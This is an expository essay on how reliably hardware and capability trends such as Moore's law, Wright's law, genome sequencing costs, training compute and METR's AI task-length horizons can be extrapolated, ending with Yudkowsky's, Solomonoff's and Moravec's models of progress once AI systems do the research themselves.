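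Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that a 20-year forecast of when transistors will reach a given price should pass the same test about nine times in ten. This assumes that the process behind the trend stays the same, and the 2005 forecast for memory will almost certainly fail. Still, the large gap between nine in ten and one in seven is a fair measure of how much reliability is lost when someone uses a hardware trend to predict the arrival of a machine that nobody knows how to build.

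Forecasts about computing have done better than forecasts in other fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of experts grade the list. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but half or fewer in every other field. It gave high marks to business computers and direct satellite broadcasts, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes the difference to trends in computing that were already visible in 1967. That seems plausible, but the list averaged only about 11 forecasts for each of nine fields, so the 80% comes from a small sample.

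Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. About 45% of the estimates turned out right. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, even by the standards of political pundits.

Kott and Perconti's own test gave a more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army technologists to grade them. Overall accuracy was quite high, though it differed sharply between information technology and technology meant for physical effects. But a forecast counted as entirely true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. A system on sale since 2005 counted the same as one that arrived in 2019. The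 study therefore tested whether forecasters could name a date by which a technology would exist, which is easier than predicting when it will arrive. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, which makes the forecasts look worse, and left out statements too vague to grade, which probably makes them look better.

A hardware trend helps with some predictions more than others. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* says that *MIT Technology Review*'s predictions of breakthrough technologies are poor. It recommends watching which electronic components are improving fastest, because cheap components make new products possible. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several futurists, scored Kurzweil's at 7% and criticized the assumption that exponential progress must continue. These findings are compatible, because a falling price can show when a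 component will be cheap enough for some use, but somebody still has to find the use and make it work. Kurzweil was often predicting those later steps.

### Wright's law, or progress by production

Moore's law treats cost as a function of time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of an airplane fell by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. On this view, costs fall because people learn from making things, and the passage of time itself has no effect.

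Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four others on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A more elaborate law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team left it out of the comparison. Wright's and Moore's laws did almost equally well, despite their different explanations, because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially. If the total ever produced doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a 20% fall every two years.

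Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the general relationship between experience curves and Moore's law. If r is the yearly growth in the logarithm of cumulative production, and ω is the change in the logarithm of cost per unit of that growth, then the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r a year. When r is constant, this yearly change is also constant, as in Moore's law. Data from such a period therefore can't show whether cost depends on cumulative production or on time, however much data there is. Distinguishing the two requires data from a period when r changes.

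Recent AI chips show how much the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law can matter. The price of a unit of computation on them falls by about a third each year, while the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. This fits Moore's law, with a constant yearly decline, and also Wright's law, with a 26% decline per doubling of production. If automated factories made production double every three months, computation after five years would still be only about seven times cheaper under Moore's law, but about 400 times cheaper under Wright's law.

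The best evidence on which figure is closer comes from the Second World War, when battlefield needs drove American arms production up and then down, whatever the weapons cost. In peacetime, lower prices can also increase production by leading people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected costs for more than 500 military products and monthly labor records for ships, aircraft and vehicles. At Ford, monthly production of one armored car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped, but the hours of work needed for each car kept falling as the total built rose. Across all the data, production experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs. If AI chips behaved the same way, computation in the example would be about 54 times cheaper after five years.

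That number is uncertain because the effect of experience varied a great deal between wartime products, and other research has found technologies whose costs fell exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially. A surge in demand can also raise prices before it lowers them. Computer memory prices rose in late 2025, when AI companies bought much of the supply. Still, the wartime evidence counts against applying Moore's law unchanged to a period when machines greatly speed up production. The law's good record comes from decades in which production grew smoothly, so it doesn't show whether the law would hold in such a period.

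### How part of Moore's law broke

For thirty years, transistors got faster as they got smaller, thanks to the rules of Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. When engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower its voltage by the same factor, the transistor takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches about 1.4 times as fast. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors, all running faster, without getting hotter.

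Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, doubled every 2.2 years between 1981 and 2000, from 5 megahertz in the IBM PC to about 2 gigahertz. It leveled off at around 3.5 gigahertz in the early 2000s because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. Below a certain voltage, transistors leak current even when they are switched off, and the leakage turns into heat. The fastest desktop chips briefly reach about 6 gigahertz, whereas extending the 1981–2000 trend to 2026 gives about 7,000 gigahertz.

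As transistors shrank, chip makers used the extra room to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that can be split up. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Training a neural network splits up very well, which is a large part of why computation for AI kept getting cheaper after ordinary programs stopped speeding up so much. Nobody extending the hardware trend in 1990 could have counted on AI training being so easy to split up.

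Trends like these seem more durable than they are when people switch to a new measure after the old trend breaks. Ilkka Tuomi made this complaint in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). Moore's original observation was about the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Tuomi argued that people had stretched it to cover processor speed, the economics of computing and even social change, and he concluded that the common versions of the law had not held. For example, a popular version says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is a doubling about every two years. If the number had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion.

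Kurzweil replied that the trend that matters is computation per dollar, and compared the mainframe he had used as a student at MIT with a notebook computer that was thousands of times faster and cost a tiny fraction as much. The two disagreed less about the facts than the tone of their exchange suggests. Tuomi was right that specific versions of Moore's law had failed or progressed more slowly than people said, and Kurzweil was right that computation per dollar had grown exponentially for decades. Tuomi's point matters more for forecasting. A forecaster who switches from clock speed to computation per dollar when clock speed stalls can always point to a trend that continued, but could not have said in advance which trend it would be.

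The industry also worked to keep the trend going. In the 1990s American chip makers began to publish a shared roadmap, which later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Its engineers assumed that chips would keep shrinking, worked out what each tool and material would have to achieve each year, and marked in red any requirement that nobody knew how to meet in a factory. Companies could then aim their research at those requirements. The last edition, dated 2015, forecast that transistor gates would stop shrinking in the early 2020s, and a broader roadmap for whole systems replaced it.

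The chip industry treated Moore's law as a target, so companies had a reason to spend more when progress threatened to fall behind, and the research effort behind each doubling did rise. The yearly shocks in the transistor record may therefore be small as much because of this extra spending as because of any regularity in the technology. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges do not separate out the effect of the spending, so they would be too narrow for a period in which nobody could or would keep paying for the next doubling.

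### Density and price in 2026

Transistor density now grows much more slowly than Moore's two-year doubling. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its 2-nanometer process in late 2025. The company advertises a density at least 15% higher than that of its main 3-nanometer process, which came about two years earlier. At that pace, a doubling takes ten years.

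The slowdown in Moore's law doesn't show up in transistor counts per product. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon. Its Rubin chip of 2026 has 336 billion on two large pieces in one package. The count per product roughly quadrupled in four years, which matches Moore's law's doubling every two years, but the count per piece only about doubled.

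Growth in computation per dollar has held up better, at 49% a year up to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Designers have given more of each AI chip to the multiplications that neural networks need. They have also shortened the numbers used, from 16 bits to 8 and now often 4, which lets a similar amount of circuitry do more operations. Both are forms of what Moore called cleverness, but the shortening must eventually stop, because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

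### Physical limits

Moore's law could run for so long because a digital circuit only has to tell yes from no. Brooks compares each component to a pile of sand on a table. Half the sand still makes a pile, so engineers could keep halving it. In this comparison, some of the piles are now down to a single grain and can't be halved again. Shrinking components also brought an unusually large gain because a chip is flat, so halving their width and length fits four times as many. Over 25 doublings, the manufacturing equipment had to become about 5,800 times more accurate for a chip to hold 33 million times as many components.

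The names of manufacturing processes make transistors sound closer to atomic scale than they are. Nothing on a 2-nanometer chip has to measure 2 nanometers, and neighboring transistor gates are still nearly 50 nanometers apart, or a couple of hundred silicon atoms. But the thinnest layers are only a few atoms thick, which is thin enough for electrons to pass straight through. Some parts have also stopped shrinking for years at a time. For example, the standard memory cell is the same size in TSMC's main 3-nanometer process as in its 5-nanometer process. Engineers can still stack transistors, though each extra layer makes heat harder to remove.

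Heat probably sets the firmer limit. Erasing a bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules, and practical chips will reach other limits long before that one. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate, with wide uncertainty, that chips of the present kind can become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023, which is fewer than eight doublings. From 1946 to 2009, the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. At that rate the remaining doublings would take 12 years, and at two years each they would take 15. The price of computation could keep falling for a while afterwards if chips became cheaper to make, but electricity would be a growing share of the cost. Extending the hardware trend far past the 2030s therefore means assuming that engineers will find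 a different kind of chip.

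## What happened to trends when the technology beneath them changed

Engineers have replaced the technology beneath a trend many times, so there is a record of how extrapolations fared. Humans did the research before and after each of these changes. Engineers thought no faster after transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and raising and training another engineer still took more than twenty years. A change of replicator would alter the researchers as well as the technology, so the past cases are an easier test of extrapolation. If extrapolation failed in those cases, that would be a reason to doubt it for a change of replicator, but success would be only weak evidence that it would work there.

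### Kurzweil's five technologies

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the best-known argument that a change of technology makes no difference to the trend. It plots the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to Kurzweil's own personal computer. These machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but computation per dollar was growing long before they existed.

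Kurzweil explains this with a feedback loop, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use the best tools of one stage to build the next, and they spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Both speed up progress. Any single technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. When one flattens, engineers move to another and the overall growth continues. He applies the law to everything from the first living cells onward.

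In "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), Ray Kurzweil gives a simple model of computing, in which V is computing power per dollar and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. If V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, then both grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time. He then adds spending, N, which grows exponentially on its own, and assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. The doubling time now shrinks. The algebra he printed gives a somewhat slower curve, but his assumptions do lead to the result he wanted. His data seemed to fit. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

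The feedback loop assumes that computers helped design better computers from the start, but the adding machines of 1910 can't have contributed much to the design of better machines. A good fit for the early decades is therefore weak evidence for the loop.

Another objection is that Kurzweil chose the measure and the machines in hindsight. A forecaster in 1910 would not have known to track speed per dollar. Kurzweil also describes the 49 machines as "famous". Machines often become famous by being much better than their predecessors, so a decade of little improvement would hardly show up on such a graph.

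The years since 2001 are a fairer test of Kurzweil's trend, because he could not choose those data points. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century implies a doubling time of about ten and a half months by 2026, whereas Epoch AI's figure for recent AI chips is 1.7 years. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. Kurzweil was right that computation per dollar would keep growing after the steady shrinking of transistors ended, which he expected by 2019, but wrong that this growth would keep accelerating. The successors to silicon he listed, such as nanotubes and optical computing, have not replaced it.

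### Slow progress until the 1940s

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus built a longer series with more machines, comparing 253 devices, starting with a clerk and a pencil. On his scale, a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 has one unit of computing power. Mechanical calculators improved on this, but not by much. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with one of its machines could do nine minutes of adding in a minute and a half. By the 1930s, mechanical calculators were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.

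Then the trend broke. Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break at 1944, though it can't reliably tell that year from its neighbors. His estimates of how fast the cost of computation fell, converted here into halving times, look like this:

| Period | Main technology | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Pencils and mechanical calculators | more than a century, if it fell at all |
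| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 14 months |

Suppose someone in 1940 had known the whole record and extended its trend to 1980. Nordhaus puts the average gain since manual calculation at around 3% a year, which is generous for the decades just before 1940. At that rate, computation would have become about three times cheaper in forty years. By Nordhaus's figures, it became roughly half a million times cheaper, so the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 150,000. At 3% a year, computation would not have reached its actual 1980 price until the 2370s.

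Even with an error range, the forecast would have missed the real price. If yearly shocks before 1940 had been as large as those Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, their method, applied to a 40-year record, would have put the optimistic end of the range a few hundred times below the central forecast. The real price was several hundred times lower still. Such ranges describe how much a trend varies within one technological regime, and a new regime began in the 1940s.

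Nordhaus warns that his data from before 1945 are crude, with some estimates of early machines differing by a factor of three. An error of that size hardly matters next to a factor of 150,000. The choice of measure makes a larger difference. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time implies that computing became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1910 and 1950, while Nordhaus's rates imply about 12 times. Part of the gap probably comes from running costs, which Nordhaus includes and which were large when a clerk had to work the machine. Kurzweil's forty-year window also spans the break, so its average growth rate hides the change a forecaster would most want to know about.

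After 1945, the record looks much more like Kurzweil's account. Engineers went from vacuum tubes to transistors to microprocessors, and the cost of computation kept falling fast. The largest change after that came around 1985, when the time it took for the cost to halve dropped from over three years to under one, though no new technology arrived that year. Nordhaus points out that three decades of progress had come from microprocessors descended from a single Intel chip of 1971. A forecaster who watched only for new technologies would have wrongly expected the trend to break in the 1950s and missed the break in 1985.

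By 1940, radio makers had used vacuum tubes for decades, and tubes switched far faster than relays. John Atanasoff had already tested a small electronic adding device in Iowa. An engineer who knew this could have predicted one large gain in computing speed, but nothing in the record suggested that the gain would repeat every few years for the rest of the century.

### DNA sequencing after 2007

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007, halving every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. Laboratories then replaced machines that read up to 96 fragments of DNA at a time with machines that read millions. Over the next four years the cost halved about every five months, falling below $8,000 by October 2011.

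That pace did not last. Sequencing a genome cost $525 in May 2022, so the cost had halved only every 2.7 years since 2011, more slowly than before the new machines. Extending the more recent trend would have produced a far worse forecast for 2022 than extending the older one. The older trend, extended from 2007, gives about $14,000 per genome, which is 27 times too high. The newer trend, extended from 2011, gives about a hundredth of a cent, which is too low by a factor of millions.

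The speedup was foreseeable, because the institute had been funding work toward a $1,000 genome since 2004 and the first of the new machines went on sale in 2005. It would have been harder to predict how many years of rapid progress the new approach would bring.

### Training compute after 2010

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla and colleagues estimated the computation used to train notable AI systems since the 1950s. It doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, a rate similar to that of the hardware, and about every six months after that. From 2010 to 2026, the older rate would multiply training computation by a little under 800, and the newer rate by about four billion.

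The hardware trend continued past 2010. Researchers found that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, kept improving with more computation and ran well on graphics chips. This gave companies, which had been spending very little, a reason to spend more. Growth in the computation used for training had looked like a hardware trend only while budgets stayed fairly flat.

Forecasters then had trouble measuring the new rate. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI now estimates a doubling time of 5.2 months for the largest language models. Over eight years, the faster rate would produce about 900 times as much growth as the slower one.

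### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks what those systems can do rather than how much hardware they use. It rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A five-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and models usually finish several times faster.

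The best models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of this speedup comes from the choice of tasks. The older set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods, and the new one lowered the time horizons of early models and raised those of recent models. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easy stretch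 between 2023 and early 2025, which would make progress in those years look faster than it was.

Even so, progress beyond the easy stretch was also fast. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of over five hours, a doubling about every 113 days. This rate comes from only two models, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 could be off by a factor of two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling times by less than 10%. The speedup is probably real, though its size is less certain.

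METR's first report mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, based on only six data points. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, in which models practice tasks by trial and error, would by then take up a sizable share of computing spending and could not keep growing so quickly. Other forecasters underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher noted that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's own forecasts felt much too conservative within a month. In May 2026, METR began to warn that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe research-related capabilities as "improving rapidly" and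 "getting harder to measure".

A trend in test results may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

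The most recent part of the trend no longer shows how fast capabilities advance when humans do the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and tentatively attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

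### How often trends jump

People remember these cases because they were dramatic, so the cases can't show how common breaks are. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, tried to count breaks by examining 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measured a jump by how many years it put a record ahead of the earlier trend. If a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two a year, and five years later it reached 800, then a hundred years of progress took five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

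The researchers called a jump substantial if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, large if it equaled at least a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside it. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a substantial jump, 15 had a large one and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. The jump in explosive power per unit of weight from nuclear weapons equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of chess programs never jumped by as much as ten years of progress.

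AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Some cases count as jumps only on certain measures. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge jump for a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

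For timing, a lasting change in the rate of progress matters more than a single jump. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) saw a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

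A sudden jump doesn't always start a faster trend. Egyptian builders went from a 62-meter pyramid to a 146-meter one in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The size of British warships followed an accelerating curve that, if extended, reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade before that, the *Great Eastern* appeared, a civilian ship about five times as heavy as any before it. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years. An accelerating curve fitted to computers could mislead in the same way.

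### Early dates, late dates and what people could have known

The next table expresses these errors as dates. It gives the year in which the earlier trend would have reached a level that the technology actually reached. It also includes processor clock speed.

| Trend extended | Level reached | Date by the trend | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of computation, up to 1940 | Price in 1980 | 2370s | 1980 |
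| Training compute, up to 2010 | Amount after doubling every six months to 2026 | 2063 | 2026 |
| Cost of a genome, 2001–2007 | $525 | 2030 | 2022 |
| Length of AI tasks, 2019–2025 | 320 minutes | June 2026 | November 2025 |
| Cost of a genome, 2007–2011 | $525 | 2013 | 2022 |
| Clock speed, 1981–2000 | 6 gigahertz | 2003 or 2004 | 2023 |

The first four levels arrived ahead of the trend and the last two behind it. Clock speed and the later genome trend had both been improving very quickly, and both slowed when engineers had used up most of the possible gains from one method. The trends that sped up did so when people found a better method or a reason to spend much more. Fast trends can also speed up, as the time horizon of AI did when it was already doubling every seven months.

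These errors matter most for anyone who treats an extrapolated date as the earliest possible one. Human researchers beat the extrapolated date by eight years for genomes and by about four centuries for computers, without thinking any faster. Computation per dollar since 1945 is the main evidence for continuity, since it kept improving as the underlying technology was replaced several times, but even there the time for the cost of computation to halve varied between 11 months and more than three years.

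People could often have predicted a break in a trend by tracking the new technology separately. Grace gives the example of the intercontinental missile, which in 1957 cut the time to send a weapon across an ocean from hours to minutes. An unpowered missile can only cross the Atlantic if it starts at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any airplane of the time. Rocket speeds were rising faster than airplane speeds, so someone watching rockets could have predicted that the record would jump once rockets had the range to cross an ocean. A graph of the fastest ocean crossings would not have shown that a jump was coming, because no rocket had yet made the crossing.

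While humans still do most of the work behind chip improvements, the doubling time of chips likewise would not reveal the early stages of a change of replicator. Someone looking for early signs would do better to track the share of the research that computer programs can do without people, even while that share is too small to affect the trend.

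## Whether Moore's law runs on calendar time or on researchers' time

These doubling times are all in calendar time. Researcher time is time as the researchers experience it. While humans did the research, nobody needed to distinguish the two, because a calendar year was also a year of work for the engineers. A program that did the same work might think faster, and at twice human speed it would experience two years of research in one calendar year.

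Yudkowsky's main objection to extending Moore's law past a change of replicator depends on this difference. The argument has four steps:

- Human thought was a major cause of Moore's law.
- All the data come from people whose brains ran at the same speed.
- The data therefore fit two hypotheses equally well: that computing speed doubles every 18 months of calendar time, or that it doubles every 18 months of researcher time.
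- If researchers start to think much faster, the hypotheses give different forecasts, and what we know about how people design chips favors researcher time.

(Yudkowsky uses the popular 18-month figure, and applies it to speed. The argument works the same way with two years.)

Yudkowsky made the case in "The Weak Inside View", a 2008 essay that also appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one because they can predict each part precisely. For a task that closely resembles earlier ones, people do better to ask how long those took than to imagine the steps. Yudkowsky thinks both methods fail when the underlying causes have changed. He would then take what he calls a weak inside view, reasoning roughly about the causes and drawing loose conclusions only where the support strongly favors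 one side.

In 2008 he said he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015. But he objected to graphs like Kurzweil's, which continue smoothly to the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By then, something other than a human brain would presumably be designing the chips.

### Engineers who already use computers

Researchers may have changed even if their brains haven't, because their tools have improved enormously. Nobody could design a modern chip without a computer. Since each generation of chips helps people design the next, the recorded doubling time may already include this feedback. Tim Tyler, who often commented on Yudkowsky's posts, held roughly this view.

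Yudkowsky replied in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that putting a computer on an engineer's desk was like buying one bond and spending the interest. In his example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. His income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. To make it grow exponentially, he would have to keep reinvesting what he earns.

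He asked how much Moore's law would change if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, or if someone gave them computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could run programs but not learn how the computers worked. He guessed that the doubling time would go from 18 months to about 19 in the first case and about 17 in the second.

A commenter called Jed, who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, thought this was wrong. A chip's slowest paths limit its speed, and engineers find those paths by simulating the physics. More computing power lets them simulate more accurately and leave smaller safety margins. Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, design cycles would run hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and much of the physical experimentation needed to develop a new process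 would go no faster. Intel might therefore have produced much more adventurous designs without fitting more transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky thanked Jed and said he hadn't known that chip makers relied so heavily on physics simulations.

Jed's estimate was also a guess, though a better informed one. Later events give Yudkowsky some support. The speed of individual processors stalled around 2004, yet nine years later he still described transistor density as on track. If progress had depended closely on how fast one processor could run a simulation, density should have fallen behind. But Jed had expected Intel to cope by splitting simulations among many processors, so this is a weak test.

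If Jed was right, the objection changes the forecast for engineers who run on the chips themselves. Each doubling might take them more than 18 months of their own time, though it could still take much less calendar time. Human engineers have always benefited from computers getting faster while they themselves worked at the same speed. A simulation that once took them a week came to take an hour. Engineers running on the chips would lose this source of progress because they would speed up along with the simulation, so it would take them as many hours of their own time on the next generation of chips as before.

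### Researchers who run on their own chips

*Sustained Strong Recursion* works through the extreme case, in which the researchers are brain emulations running on the chips they design. Let t be calendar time, y the researcher time that has passed, and s the speed of computers, with s = 1 when an emulation runs at human speed. To keep constants out of the equations, let one unit of time be how long human researchers take to make computers e (about 2.7) times faster.

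For human researchers, y and t are the same, so the history of Moore's law fits s = eᵗ and s = eʸ equally well. Suppose the second equation is the true one. Emulations running at speed s get s units of researcher time for each unit of calendar time, which means that dy/dt = s. Putting the two together gives

dy/dt = eʸ

If y = 0 at t = 0, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t), and the speed of computers is s = 1/(1 − t). This speed reaches infinity at t = 1, whereas an ordinary exponential is finite at every date.

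The same thing is easier to see one doubling at a time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky adds up the calendar time as follows, with each doubling taking 18 months of researcher time:

| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Calendar time it takes | Calendar time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | human | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 2 times human | 9 months | 27 months |
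| 3rd | 4 times human | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 4th | 8 times human | 2.25 months | 33.75 months |
| 10th | 512 times human | about a day | about a day short of 36 months |

The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... approaches 36 months without passing it. The equation gives an earlier date, 26 months, because in it the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately, while in the table they speed up only after a full doubling. If Moore's law ran on calendar time, the ten doublings would take 15 years.

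Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can do infinite computation in a finite time, so the true research curve must eventually flatten. He suggests taking whatever future one expects for Moore's law under human engineers and rescaling it to the researchers' speed. If chips would have stalled for ten years under human engineers, they would stall for ten years of researcher time, which is about eight weeks on the calendar for researchers running at 64 times human speed.

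### Why Yudkowsky does not forecast 36 months

Yudkowsky describes the scenario as "not the tiniest bit realistic". It requires customers and investors, as well as researchers, to run on the chips, and robots to speed up at the same rate. It also leaves out the changes he considers most important, which are running extra copies of the best researchers and trying to make the emulations more intelligent. He expects better minds to matter much more than faster ones.

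Of these omissions, smarter researchers would bring the date closer and slow factories would delay it, so 36 months is neither a lower nor an upper limit. The example illustrates the difference between using computers and running on them. Yudkowsky applies the sealed-box test again. If someone gave the emulations chips from six doublings ahead, they would immediately make progress 64 times as fast on the calendar, while human engineers using the same chips would speed up far less.

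Elsewhere in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gives another reason for making only qualitative predictions. Real research has bottlenecks, lucky finds and sudden insights. When the results of research also determine its speed, a small irregularity early on changes the timing of everything after it. He therefore defends only the claim that progress ought to speed up if minds a million times faster than ours took over the research.

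Yudkowsky's claim has no deadline, but it would be wrong if much faster minds took over chip research and the doubling time stayed at 18 months. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if a superintelligence made slower progress than human engineers. One reader's complaint that forecasts without dates can't be refuted is therefore only partly fair. Still, the claim can't be used to date events, because the size of the speed-up is unknown.

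### Solomonoff's and Moravec's earlier models

The idea of tying progress to the amount of research, and not to the calendar, is older than Yudkowsky's essays. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once machines could do computer science. He assumed that the cost of computation halved every four years with human scientists alone, and that the pace was proportional to the size of the scientific community. When artificial scientists had doubled the community, the cost would therefore halve every two years. Cheaper computation would in turn buy more artificial scientists:

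dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the community, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and A is a constant that produces the four-year halving time when c = 1. With any steady spending, c reaches infinity in a finite time. If a year's budget would buy artificial scientists equivalent to the whole human community at the starting price, this takes less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

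Solomonoff's model adds researchers and Yudkowsky's speeds them up, but both reach infinity because more research makes research faster. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally either. He pointed out that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid, and he instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. He also noted that the steady fall in cost had depended on a series of radically new technologies, and that only faith supported the expectation that more would be discovered.

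Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, arrived at the equation that Yudkowsky later used. In Moravec's version, each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is an infinity. He considered a mixture the most realistic, with people working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtake them:

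dW/dt = 1 + V

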